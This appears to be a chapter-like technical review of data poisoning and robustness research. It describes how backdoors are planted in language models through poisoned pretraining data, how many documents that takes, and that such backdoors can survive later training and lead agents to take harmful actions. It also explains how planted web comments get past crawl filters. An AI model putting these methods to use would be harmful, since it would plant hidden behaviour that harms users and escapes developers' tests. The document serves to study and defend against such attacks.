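Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything. Halder and colleagues measured this damage as a rise in perplexity, which is higher the worse a language model predicts a text. The loss is almost flat near its minimum, so a small shift in the weights barely raises it. If the loss is smooth, the damage grows with the square of the share of faulty data, so going from 1% to 2% quadruples it. In their training runs, the damage also followed a power of that share, but the exponent was not a whole number and varied with the model's size and the length of training. A simplified model in which rare examples carry much of the information can produce such exponents.

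Developers can notice general damage to a model in ordinary tests. An attacker plants a backdoor by poisoning the training data, but the backdoor takes effect only when an input contains its trigger, so tests without the trigger will miss it.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which made larger models seem harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

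One study trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The training text included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase led from ordinary prose into gibberish. The study also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models. Each model was tested by adding the trigger to 300 prompts and measuring how much the perplexity of the output rose. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text.

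The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only about a twentieth of that share, 0.00016%, of the largest model's, yet the attack was no weaker. In a second experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The same held in fine-tuning, although *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) finds that the minimum number of poisoned examples needed there seems to depend on how many examples the model processes at a time.

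This is probably because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does not contradict the planted link. In the dose example, by contrast, every correct record weakens the effect of the false ones.

However, the figure of 250 is for a simple backdoor, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The study didn't test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

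In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a harmful action planted in pretraining data would survive later training on clean data. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they had poisoned, then used clean data to turn the models into agents, which carry out actions on a computer. The planted behaviour survived. When the trigger was something that can turn up in a user's ordinary request, the smallest model took the harmful action at least once in 32 tries on 13.1% of the test prompts, the middle one on 51.9% and the largest on 92.7%. When the trigger was a rare string, even the largest model did so on only 10.5% of prompts. The poisoning did not show up in standard benchmark scores, where the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% after the first stage of training and the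 clean one 58.3%.

When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents in a single run, the rare string triggered the harmful action on 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues got a far stronger effect with a tenth as many documents, but they were planting gibberish output in a model that had not been trained further. A harmful action that has to survive later training is evidently harder to plant.

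Size had the opposite effect in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). The planted text had no trigger and favoured one of two rival companies. When it made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, it raised the models' preference for that company by about 19 percentage points at every size. After the models were trained as assistants on clean data, 7.4 points of that increase remained in the smallest (65 million parameters) and 2.6 in the largest (1.3 billion). Perhaps a preference that shows in ordinary use is easier for later training to weaken than a response that appears only with a trigger. The studies also differ in model size and later training, so we can't infer much about today's largest models from either trend.

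When an ordinary request triggers the poisoned behavior, an attack is harder to tell from an accident. The user may be innocent and doing a routine task, while the attacker acted earlier, by poisoning the training data. Someone who saw only that session would take the failure for a malfunction.

### False claims that need no trigger

In a simpler kind of poisoning, false text teaches a model false answers. Jia and colleagues report that Daniel Alber and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker can poison medical language models by adding unsupported medical claims to their training text, and that even small amounts of false information can affect a model.

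The same weakness appears outside medicine. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training language models on paired true and false versions of the same facts. When half or more of the material was false, over 55% of the answers flipped from right to wrong, but overall performance held up.

Misinformation that already circulates online can also corrupt a model trained on it. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, 183 people faced legal action, and police had charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained language models on text that included 100 passages of these posts, and trained others on corrected posts or neutral text. They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings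 about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. Models trained on the false posts asserted that there had been arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for corrected posts and 1 of 36 for neutral text.

### Pages of unknown origin

The training algorithm receives only the text. Suppose three people publish the same false sentence about vaccines, one by mistake, one to sell a supplement, and one to corrupt a chatbot. Each copy would produce the same gradient at the same point in training. Readers can't easily tell the three apart either. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) points out that misinformation and disinformation are hard to distinguish without information about the author's intent.

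Web collections already hold many such pages without any known attack. For 12 disputed medical claims, Jia and colleagues estimated how many documents supported each one. In Dolma, an open collection of training text, about 46,000 documents supported a link between vaccines and autism, or 31% of those that either supported or rejected it. Support came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles. The best-supported claims were that fluoride in drinking water raises the risk of cancer and that magnet therapy helps arthritis, and none of three models trained on open collections denied either. General-purpose models supported the false claims in 10% of their answers when asked whether there was evidence, but in 31% when the question was phrased as if the claim were true.

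For these claims, the share of pages that supported the claim predicted the models' false answers better than the number of such pages did. For backdoors, the number was the better predictor. This difference is consistent with how training works, because pages that refute a false claim about vaccines counteract the weight updates from pages that support it, while the training data has no pages that refute a backdoor trigger.

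An attacker can reach the same collections through ordinary websites. Graf and colleagues examined 181,857 crawled pages and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They simulated planted comments on stored copies to avoid harming real sites. About 72% of the comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments got through the filters. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of crawled pages could carry a planted comment into the training data, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in a recent open collection. Advertisements would not work for this attack because their text is missing from the stored pages.

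### Defences that depend on the cause

Access control limits who can add or change records, which helps against people without permission. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* reports that 200 to 400 poisoned images are enough to create a backdoor in an image classifier, whether it trains on 10,000 images or a million. A single insider could add that many over weeks or months. Logs and limits on each person's edits would make this harder, but they do little about a careful employee's honest mistakes in diagnosis.

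In a source check, developers look at where a page came from and who could have altered it. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages that let anyone post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page over time to spot newly added comments. Relying less on open sites also means losing some knowledge. Jia and colleagues found that 56% of the documents that led models to interpret "BM" as "breast milk" came from patient forums, the sort of open site that a cautious developer might drop.

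Filtering, deduplication and checks against trusted knowledge depend only on the text, so they can remove both honest mistakes and planted lies. But common filters are too coarse to target either. The filters that Graf and colleagues tested kept 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments and 5.5% of pages with planted ones, which was not a significant difference. Jia and colleagues note that such filters usually target profanity and hate speech rather than subtle medical errors.

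As with attacks on inputs, a partly effective defense may not help. If someone plants 2,500 poisoned documents, a filter that catches 90% of them leaves 250, which was enough to create the gibberish backdoor.

When other sites copy a mistaken page, deduplication stops it from counting hundreds of times, but it made no difference to the planted comments. Having a model rewrite the training text removed the effect of gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims kept their meaning.

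Checking claims against trusted knowledge is the most direct remedy for false medical text, since a claim's truth doesn't depend on its author's motive, but it is difficult. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), two doctoral candidates in medicine looked for planted texts among 200 medical texts of the kind a model might retrieve during use. Their average F1 score was 0.49 when 10% of the texts were planted and 0.09 when 1% were, where a score of 1 means finding every planted text with no false alarms.

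Checking the finished model's answers doesn't fully make up for this. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu taught small models false capitals and then had them answer yes-or-no questions in a guessing game. The smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one in 63 choices, and in 26 of those it still got the fact right when tested directly.

Checking documents against a medical reference will not catch one that links a trigger to gibberish, because such a document makes no medical claim. For backdoors in agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check each action before it runs, whatever triggered it, for instance by asking a person to confirm risky actions.

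## Training methods for each kind of robustness

A training set without errors or poison can still produce a fragile model, because ordinary training teaches the model to use any pattern that predicts the right answer, even a strange one. Yin and colleagues removed all but the lowest frequencies from ImageNet photographs, leaving little more than blobs of colour, and a network trained on the results still classified over 30% of such images correctly. When they kept only fine detail that people can barely see, accuracy reached 50%. Such patterns stop working when something disturbs them, such as a new camera or an attacker.

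Methods for training robust models differ in the data over which they average the loss. A developer can add varied examples, replace each example with the perturbed version that most increases the loss, or minimize the average loss on the worst distribution in a set.

### Varied and augmented data

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

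$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)$$

To prepare a model for natural shifts, the developer can collect examples from more sources, such as more makes of scanner. Augmentation costs less, and it adds altered copies of existing examples while keeping their correct answers. The formula stays the same, but the average covers more kinds of input.

Training on varied alterations works better than training on a single kind. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations tuned for accuracy on clean images. They first removed its brightness and contrast changes, because the benchmark includes both. Average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 86% with AutoAugment, 83% with Gaussian noise training, 81% with adversarial training, and 77% with ordinary training. Compared with ordinary training, AutoAugment also improved accuracy on fog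 (from 90% to 95%) and contrast (from 82% to 95%), where Gaussian noise and adversarial training reduced accuracy. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly with AutoAugment, from 96.3% to 96.9%, but fell to 87.3% with adversarial training.

The ranking of methods depends partly on the metric. Mean corruption error divides a network's error rate on each corruption by that of an ordinarily trained network, then averages the ratios as percentages. The ordinary network therefore scores 100, and lower is better. AutoAugment scored 64. Adversarial training scored 108, worse than ordinary training, even though its average accuracy was higher. Its error rate on fog, for example, rose from 10% to 27%, a ratio of 2.7, which outweighs several large improvements on noise.

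AutoAugment still made the network slightly worse on pixelated images and at some frequencies. Augmentation with common changes also does not protect against attackers. Laugros and colleagues trained a network on ten such changes, and it was as easy to attack as an ordinary one.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training minimises the adversarial risk $R_{adv}$ by alternating between an inner attack and an outer update. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) describe these steps in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. For each batch, the algorithm holds the weights fixed and searches the allowed set $S$ for the perturbations that raise the loss most. It then holds the perturbed inputs fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. The updated model is vulnerable to different perturbations, so the next round needs a new search.

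Each step of projected gradient descent takes about as much computation as an ordinary weight update, so a three-step search roughly quadruples the computation needed for training.

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on clean inputs when they had few training examples, especially of MNIST digits. With more examples, the benefit shrank and eventually turned into a loss. Some researchers regard adversarial training as the "ultimate" form of data augmentation because it always adds the most confusing version of each example, but this view doesn't fully explain the loss, since augmentation should improve accuracy on clean inputs.

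Yin and colleagues found that successful attacks on an ordinary network contain more high-frequency content than natural images do. After adversarial training, the attacks shift towards low frequencies and their spectrum resembles that of natural images. The network can't ignore low frequencies as easily as high ones, because it still needs the broad variations in brightness and colour that make up most of a photograph. This may be why training on noise with fog's frequency profile made a network worse on real fog.

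Removing fine detail, for example by JPEG compression, is a poor defence. An ordinary network makes errors at almost every frequency, so an attacker can search the remaining frequencies for one that still causes them.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the average loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set $\mathcal{P}$, called the ambiguity set:

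$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

"Sup" means the largest value, or the value that the losses approach if there is no largest one. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how many newspapers a vendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

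The set $\mathcal{P}$ determines what the method protects against. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains only the training distribution, DRO is ordinary risk minimisation. If it contains every mixture of some known groups, such as X-rays from different scanners, the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so training concentrates on that group. This suits natural shifts in which a rare group becomes common, but it can't prepare a model for a scanner whose images are missing from the training data.

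Other sets allow the examples themselves to change. A Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution has to move to become another. In a dataset of 100 X-rays, a limit of $r=1$ on the ∞-Wasserstein distance restricts the largest move, so each X-ray can change by at most 1. The same limit on the 1-Wasserstein distance restricts the average move, so one X-ray could change by 100 if the other 99 stay the same.

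With the ∞-Wasserstein set, DRO is equivalent to adversarial training. Applying the most damaging perturbation of size $r$ to every example produces the worst distribution in the set, and its average loss is $R_{adv}$ with $\epsilon=r$. Kuhn and colleagues prove this under mild conditions.

Training with the 1-Wasserstein set is closer to ordinary training. If the loss is convex in the input and its maximum rate of increase is $K$, the worst-case loss equals the average loss plus $rK$. Training then minimises the average loss plus a penalty on sensitivity to the input. Neural networks generally don't have convex losses, so this formula is only a guide for them.

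Ambiguity sets based on φ-divergences, which compare the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same outcomes, mainly change how much each example counts. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) finds no strong theoretical connection between these sets and adversarial training. A hospital therefore can't tell from the name "distributionally robust" alone whether a model will withstand an attacker, a new scanner or neither.

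### Why an attack can make spurious features useful

Since adversarial training is DRO with a particular set, it protects against natural shifts inside that set. It can make a model worse at shifts outside it. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show how with a linear model that predicts a number $Y$ from features $X$:

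$$Y=\langle X,\theta^{opt}\rangle+W$$

The angle brackets denote the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. $W$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_w$, and the features are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Core features determine $Y$. Spurious features correlate with the core features but have a weight of zero in $\theta^{opt}$.

The attacker may add any $\delta$ whose size $\|\delta\|_p$ is at most $\epsilon$. An ℓ1 attack limits the sum of the absolute changes to all features, an ℓ2 attack limits the Euclidean length of the change, and an ℓ∞ attack limits the largest change to any one feature. The adversarial loss is

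$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2\Big]$$

The attack changes the prediction by $\langle\delta,\theta\rangle$. By Hölder's inequality, the most it can achieve is $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. An attacker who pushes in the direction of the existing error therefore produces a squared error of

$$\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

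The quantity $\|\theta\|_q$ is called the dual norm of the weights. An ℓ1 attacker does the most damage by applying the whole perturbation budget to the feature with the largest absolute weight, so the dual norm is that absolute weight ($q=\infty$). An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by $\epsilon$, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights ($q=1$). For an ℓ2 attacker, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of the weight vector ($q=2$).

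It remains to average over the data. Before the attack, the error $Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance

$$\sigma^2=(\theta-\theta^{opt})^T\Sigma(\theta-\theta^{opt})+\sigma_w^2$$

Its square averages $\sigma^2$ and its absolute value averages $c_1\sigma$, with $c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$. Multiplying out the squared error gives $\sigma^2+2c_1\sigma\epsilon\|\theta\|_q+\epsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$. With $c_2=1-c_1^2\approx0.36$, this becomes

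$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta)=c_2\sigma^2+\big(c_1\sigma+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

Without an attack, $\epsilon$ is zero and the loss is just $\sigma^2$, which is lowest at $\theta^{opt}$. Under attack, large weights also increase the loss, so a model with a slightly larger $\sigma$ but a smaller dual norm may have a lower loss, even if it puts weight on spurious features.

Suppose a model has one core and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The best ordinary weights are $(1,0)$. Moving to $(0.5,0.5)$ hardly changes the predictions, because the two features are nearly equal, but it lowers the dual norm of the weights from 1 to 0.71 under an ℓ2 attack and to 0.5 under an ℓ1 attack. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the norm stays at 1. The table gives the resulting losses for $\sigma_w=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.5$.

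| Weights | No attack | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$, core feature only | 0.010 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| $(0.5,0.5)$, both features | 0.015 | 0.126 | 0.209 | 0.363 |

Sharing the weight between the two features makes the model much better under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks and slightly worse under ℓ∞. (Shrinking both weights a little would lower the ℓ2 loss further.) On new data where the two features are unrelated, the loss without an attack stays at 0.010 for the core-only model but rises from 0.015 to 0.51 for the model that uses both.

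The ℓ∞ result changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale, because a change of $\epsilon$ is then smaller relative to the feature's values. If those values are three times as large, a weight of one third on the spurious feature alone predicts $Y$ almost as well as the core feature does. The dual norm is then 0.33 instead of 1, and the loss under the ℓ∞ attack falls from 0.340 to 0.104.

In a photograph, the background can be the spurious feature. If a classifier recognises cows only by the animal, an ℓ2 attacker can use the whole perturbation budget on the animal, but if the classifier also uses the grass, the attacker has to divide the budget between them. An ℓ∞ attacker can alter every pixel without dividing a budget, so the grass helps only if it is a strong enough signal to survive small changes. In both cases, the benefit is lost when the background changes, such as when the cow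 is on a beach.

Moayeri and colleagues also simulated cases with more features. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the share of squared weight on spurious features grew with the attacker's budget. Under ℓ1 attacks, it levelled off when all features had equal weight, which would be a 60% share with four core and six spurious features. The theorem assumes that core and spurious features are separate inputs, which isn't always true of real images. An overall colour tint, for example, affects both the object and the background.

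### Tests on image classifiers

To see whether real networks behave this way, Moayeri and colleagues compared twenty adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with ordinarily trained ones on five benchmarks. The twenty classifiers covered two network sizes (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50), two attack types (ℓ2 and ℓ∞), and five attack budgets for each type.

Two benchmarks paste objects onto new backgrounds. In ImageNet-9, the new background comes from an image of either the same class or a random class. The accuracy gap between these two cases was larger than with ordinary training for nine of the ten models adversarially trained with ℓ2 perturbations and five of the ten trained with ℓ∞ perturbations. For the ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ2 budget, a random background cut accuracy by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for the ordinarily trained network. In Waterbirds, 95% of the training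 images show land birds on land or water birds on water. Accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell more than with ordinary training for all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models.

Moayeri and colleagues added noise to either the important part of the image or the rest, using RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M. Networks trained with larger ℓ2 budgets were less sensitive to noise in the important part relative to the rest. The same happened for ℓ∞ models on RIVAL10, which has ten classes, but not on Salient ImageNet-1M, which has a thousand. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that backgrounds are a weaker signal with so many classes, which would fit the theory's condition about scale.

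The last benchmark, ObjectNet, consists of real photographs of household objects in unfamiliar positions and settings. Adversarially trained networks were less accurate on it than their lower ImageNet accuracy would explain. On ImageNet-C, whose corruptions damage object and background together, their accuracy fell only in proportion to their accuracy on clean images. The extra drop on ObjectNet therefore seems specific to shifts that separate objects from their usual surroundings, although ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint.

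These ImageNet results are less favourable to adversarial training than the CIFAR-10 results, where it raised accuracy on noise and blur outright. On both datasets, the effect depends on the distribution shift.

Spurious features can make a model harder to attack. When Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images so that tint correlated with class, ordinary training produced networks that were more accurate under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. This contradicts the common view that attackers always exploit spurious features.

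A more recent paper, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026), qualifies the result for ℓ∞ attacks. Wang and colleagues varied how strongly a spurious feature correlated with the label and how clearly each feature separated the two classes. ℓ∞ perturbations reduced accuracy on balanced test data when the correlation was strong and the spurious feature separated the classes more clearly than the core feature. They could improve accuracy when the correlation was moderate, or when the core feature separated the classes more clearly. This might explain why some of Moayeri and colleagues' larger ℓ∞ models seemed to rely less on backgrounds, which their own theory did not predict. Wang and colleagues tested only simulated data with two features, because the separability of features in real images is hard to measure.

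### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Adversarial training usually also lowers accuracy on unshifted images. In Moayeri and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-50 trained without it classified 75.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Adversarially trained versions scored 74.1% with the smallest ℓ2 budget and 56.1% with the largest. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable.

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a case in which adversarial robustness requires giving up some accuracy. One feature equals the correct answer, +1 or −1, 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, each Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean slightly on the side of the correct answer. If there are 10,000 weak features with means 0.03 from zero, their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses the average is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature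 by 0.06 toward the wrong answer moves the means to the wrong side, and this classifier's accuracy drops below 1%. The shift doesn't change the sign of the strong feature, but a classifier that uses only that feature is right just 95% of the time.

The theorem applies to every possible classifier for this problem. A classifier that misclassifies a fraction $\delta$ of ordinary inputs can correctly classify at most a fraction $19\delta$ of attacked inputs. Accuracy under attack therefore can't exceed 19% when ordinary accuracy is 99%, or 76% when it is 96%. More data would not help, because the limit comes from the data distribution.

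*Fundamental tradeoffs in distributionally adversarial training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) extends this to an adversary who chooses a whole test distribution from a Wasserstein ball. With unlimited data, it finds a trade-off between ordinary and adversarial risk in linear regression, in classification of two Gaussian classes and in learning a nonlinear function.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that accuracy and robustness need not trade off if the classes are well separated. If any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is right on every input and stays right under any perturbation smaller than $r$. The weak features of Tsipras and colleagues don't meet this condition because their Gaussian distributions overlap. The two theorems are therefore compatible, and the dispute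 is about whether real data are more like the separated case or the overlapping one.

Human vision suggests that photographs can be classified both accurately and robustly, though Tsipras and colleagues point out that models beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile patterns that people ignore. Even if a robust classifier exists, training may not find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of problems that each have a perfectly robust classifier, and for which a learning algorithm can easily find a perfectly accurate one. It argues that a classifier with both properties may still be impossible to learn from the data.

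In practice, part of the ordinary accuracy lost in robust training seems to be due to limited data and imperfect methods. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) notes that extra unlabelled data can improve the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. On ImageNet, the training method in *Generalist++* (2025) raised a robust ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy from 64.0% to 65.5% and slightly improved its robustness. The improved accuracy is still about ten points below that of the ordinary ResNet-50 in Moayeri and colleagues' tests.

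Training against stronger attacks can reduce clean accuracy while barely improving robustness. In a CIFAR-10 comparison in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), a larger attack budget during training lowered one method's clean accuracy from 82.1% to 77.6%, while its accuracy under the strongest attack rose only from 50.7% to 50.9%.

### Large pretrained models

Larger models and more training data improve robustness, but slowly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, ten times as much data reduced the success rate of attacks by 3.2%, and a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more images. Many of the "attacks" were random noise, common corruptions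 or changes of artistic style, so the results are at least as relevant to natural robustness as to adversarial robustness. The study also found that adversarial fine-tuning helped with changes in structure but not with changes in colour.

The timing of adversarial training matters for foundation models. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, can classify images from a list of class names without training on that task. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports that two methods of adversarially fine-tuning CLIP after its original training cut its accuracy on ImageNet-A by about 50 and 45 points, and on ObjectNet by about 30. It attributes the losses to fine-tuning on ImageNet, which is much less varied than CLIP's original data.

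The paper's own model, ΔCLIP, used adversarial training on diverse data from pretraining onwards. It matched or beat ordinary CLIP models on clean images and was far more robust than the fine-tuned versions. This is the best evidence here that a large model can largely avoid the trade-off. However, the comparison isn't controlled, because OpenAI trained CLIP on a private dataset. An ordinary model trained on the same data as ΔCLIP might have been more accurate still.

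Fine-tuning methods that use less compute have reduced the loss of clean accuracy but not eliminated it. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses detailed captions instead of class names to guide the attacks during training, and improves both clean and robust accuracy over earlier robust versions of CLIP. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026), average accuracy under a small attack budget was about 12% higher with a caption-based method than with methods based on class names, and 6.5% higher when the budget was doubled. The original CLIP still had the best accuracy on clean images, but no robustness to attack.

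Developers also apply adversarial training to text. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes training large language models this way against jailbreak prompts. The set of allowed changes is harder to define for text than for images, since a small change to a sentence can alter its meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it.

If the robustness from adversarial pretraining carried over to new tasks, a model would need adversarial training only once. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that this can happen in a simplified version of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. After adversarial pretraining on many classification tasks, the model can learn a new task from examples in its input and classify robustly, with no further training. Ordinary pretraining can't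 produce the same robustness, even with unlimited tasks and examples. However, the robust model needs more examples for each new task, and its accuracy on clean inputs can be lower even with infinite data.

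## Whether one kind of test predicts the other

To tell whether a training method has worked, developers usually test natural and adversarial robustness separately. Collecting and labelling new photographs takes a lot of human work, but a program can blur or attack existing ones automatically. If these automated tests predicted accuracy on new photographs, developers could skip most of that work. The best evidence on whether they do comes from ImageNet classifiers, which researchers have put through many tests of both kinds.

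### How each test is built

The most direct test of natural robustness uses a newly collected dataset. Researchers made ImageNetV2 by gathering new photographs with the procedure used for ImageNet's test set. Other examples are ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. People review the labels, so a perfect classifier would do as well on these images as on the originals. People are about equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but most ImageNet classifiers are about 12 percentage points less accurate on ImageNetV2, as Fang, Ilharco and colleagues report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022).

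The designer of a simulated-corruption test such as ImageNet-C knows exactly what changed and can repeat the test on any model, but the test covers only changes the designer thought of.

An attack test measures a model's accuracy on the most damaging changes that a search can find within the bound $\epsilon$, so a weak search makes the model look more robust than it is. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public ranking, to address this. They test every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, and also invite attacks designed for a particular defence.

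Tests on video frames combine features of natural and adversarial tests. Each test covers one frame, the ten before it and the ten after it, and scores the model on the frame it handles worst. The frames are unaltered and look alike to a person, but choosing the worst one is a small search for errors.

ImageNet-A also lies between the two kinds of test. Its photographs are unmodified, but they were selected because a classifier got them wrong. Unlike an attack, this selection was done only once, using a ResNet-50, and every later model is tested on the same images. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports that an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 0.1% of ImageNet-A correctly. VGG13, an older network that is less accurate on ImageNet, scored 2.2%, presumably because the images were not selected for its errors.

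*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports that above the ResNet-50's level, each additional point of ImageNet accuracy brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The paper also describes a similar case in language. When researchers published Swag, a filtered test of common-sense inference, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%. Filtering against one model can therefore produce a test that is hard mainly for models of that model's generation.

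### Separating robustness from accuracy

A more accurate classifier usually does better on shifted images too, even if nobody has tried to make it robust. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues ask how accurate an ordinary model with the same ImageNet score would be on the shifted images. They call this baseline $\beta$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its accuracy beyond the baseline:

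$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one. Relative robustness compares a specially trained model $f'$ with the model $f$ it came from, using only the shifted images:

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

Suppose ordinary models always lose 12 points on the shifted images, so $\beta(x)=x-12$. An ordinary model $f$ scores 76% on the standard images and 64% on the shifted ones. After special training it becomes $f'$, which scores 68% and 60%. An ordinary model that scores 68% on the standard images would score 56% on the shifted ones, so $\rho(f')=60-56=4$ points. But $\tau(f')=60-64=-4$ points. The training reduced the loss under the shift from 12 points to 8, but it also lowered accuracy on both sets of images.

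If the training had instead produced scores of 80% and 68%, $\tau$ would be 4 and $\rho$ would be zero, because the model would have become more accurate without becoming more robust. Taori and colleagues argue that a useful method should make both numbers positive. None of the models they tested had large values of both.

In real data, the baseline is a line fitted to models' accuracies on ordinary and shifted images, rather than a constant gap between them. Taori and colleagues fitted this line to models with standard training, after rescaling the accuracies to stretch differences near 0% and 100%. The fit was almost perfect for ImageNetV2 ($r^2=1.00$) and close for ObjectNet ($r^2=0.95$). Different network designs therefore changed accuracy on shifted images almost entirely by changing accuracy on ordinary images.

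### What 204 models showed

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, about a hundred times as many evaluations as in earlier studies. Seventy-eight of the models were trained in the ordinary way, 86 used a technique meant to make them robust, such as adversarial training or special augmentation, and 30 were trained on much more data. The conditions included seven natural shifts, 38 kinds of corruption, and adversarial attacks with several perturbation bounds.

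Many of the special methods improved robustness to corruptions or attacks, but these gains hardly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for the average over corruptions and −0.05 for attacks, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none. Corruption scores therefore accounted for only about 6% (0.24 squared) of the variation in effective robustness between models. Results on the other natural shifts were similar.

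Performance under some individual corruptions, such as brightness changes and Gaussian blur, correlated more strongly with performance on new datasets than the average across corruptions did. However, models trained on these corruptions did not gain substantial effective robustness on the new datasets.

The weak correlations may also reflect how little natural robustness there was to predict. Among the more accurate models, the highest effective robustness on the new datasets was around two points, for a network trained on 11,000 classes instead of the usual 1,000. Networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points. A large dataset didn't guarantee a gain, since one network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

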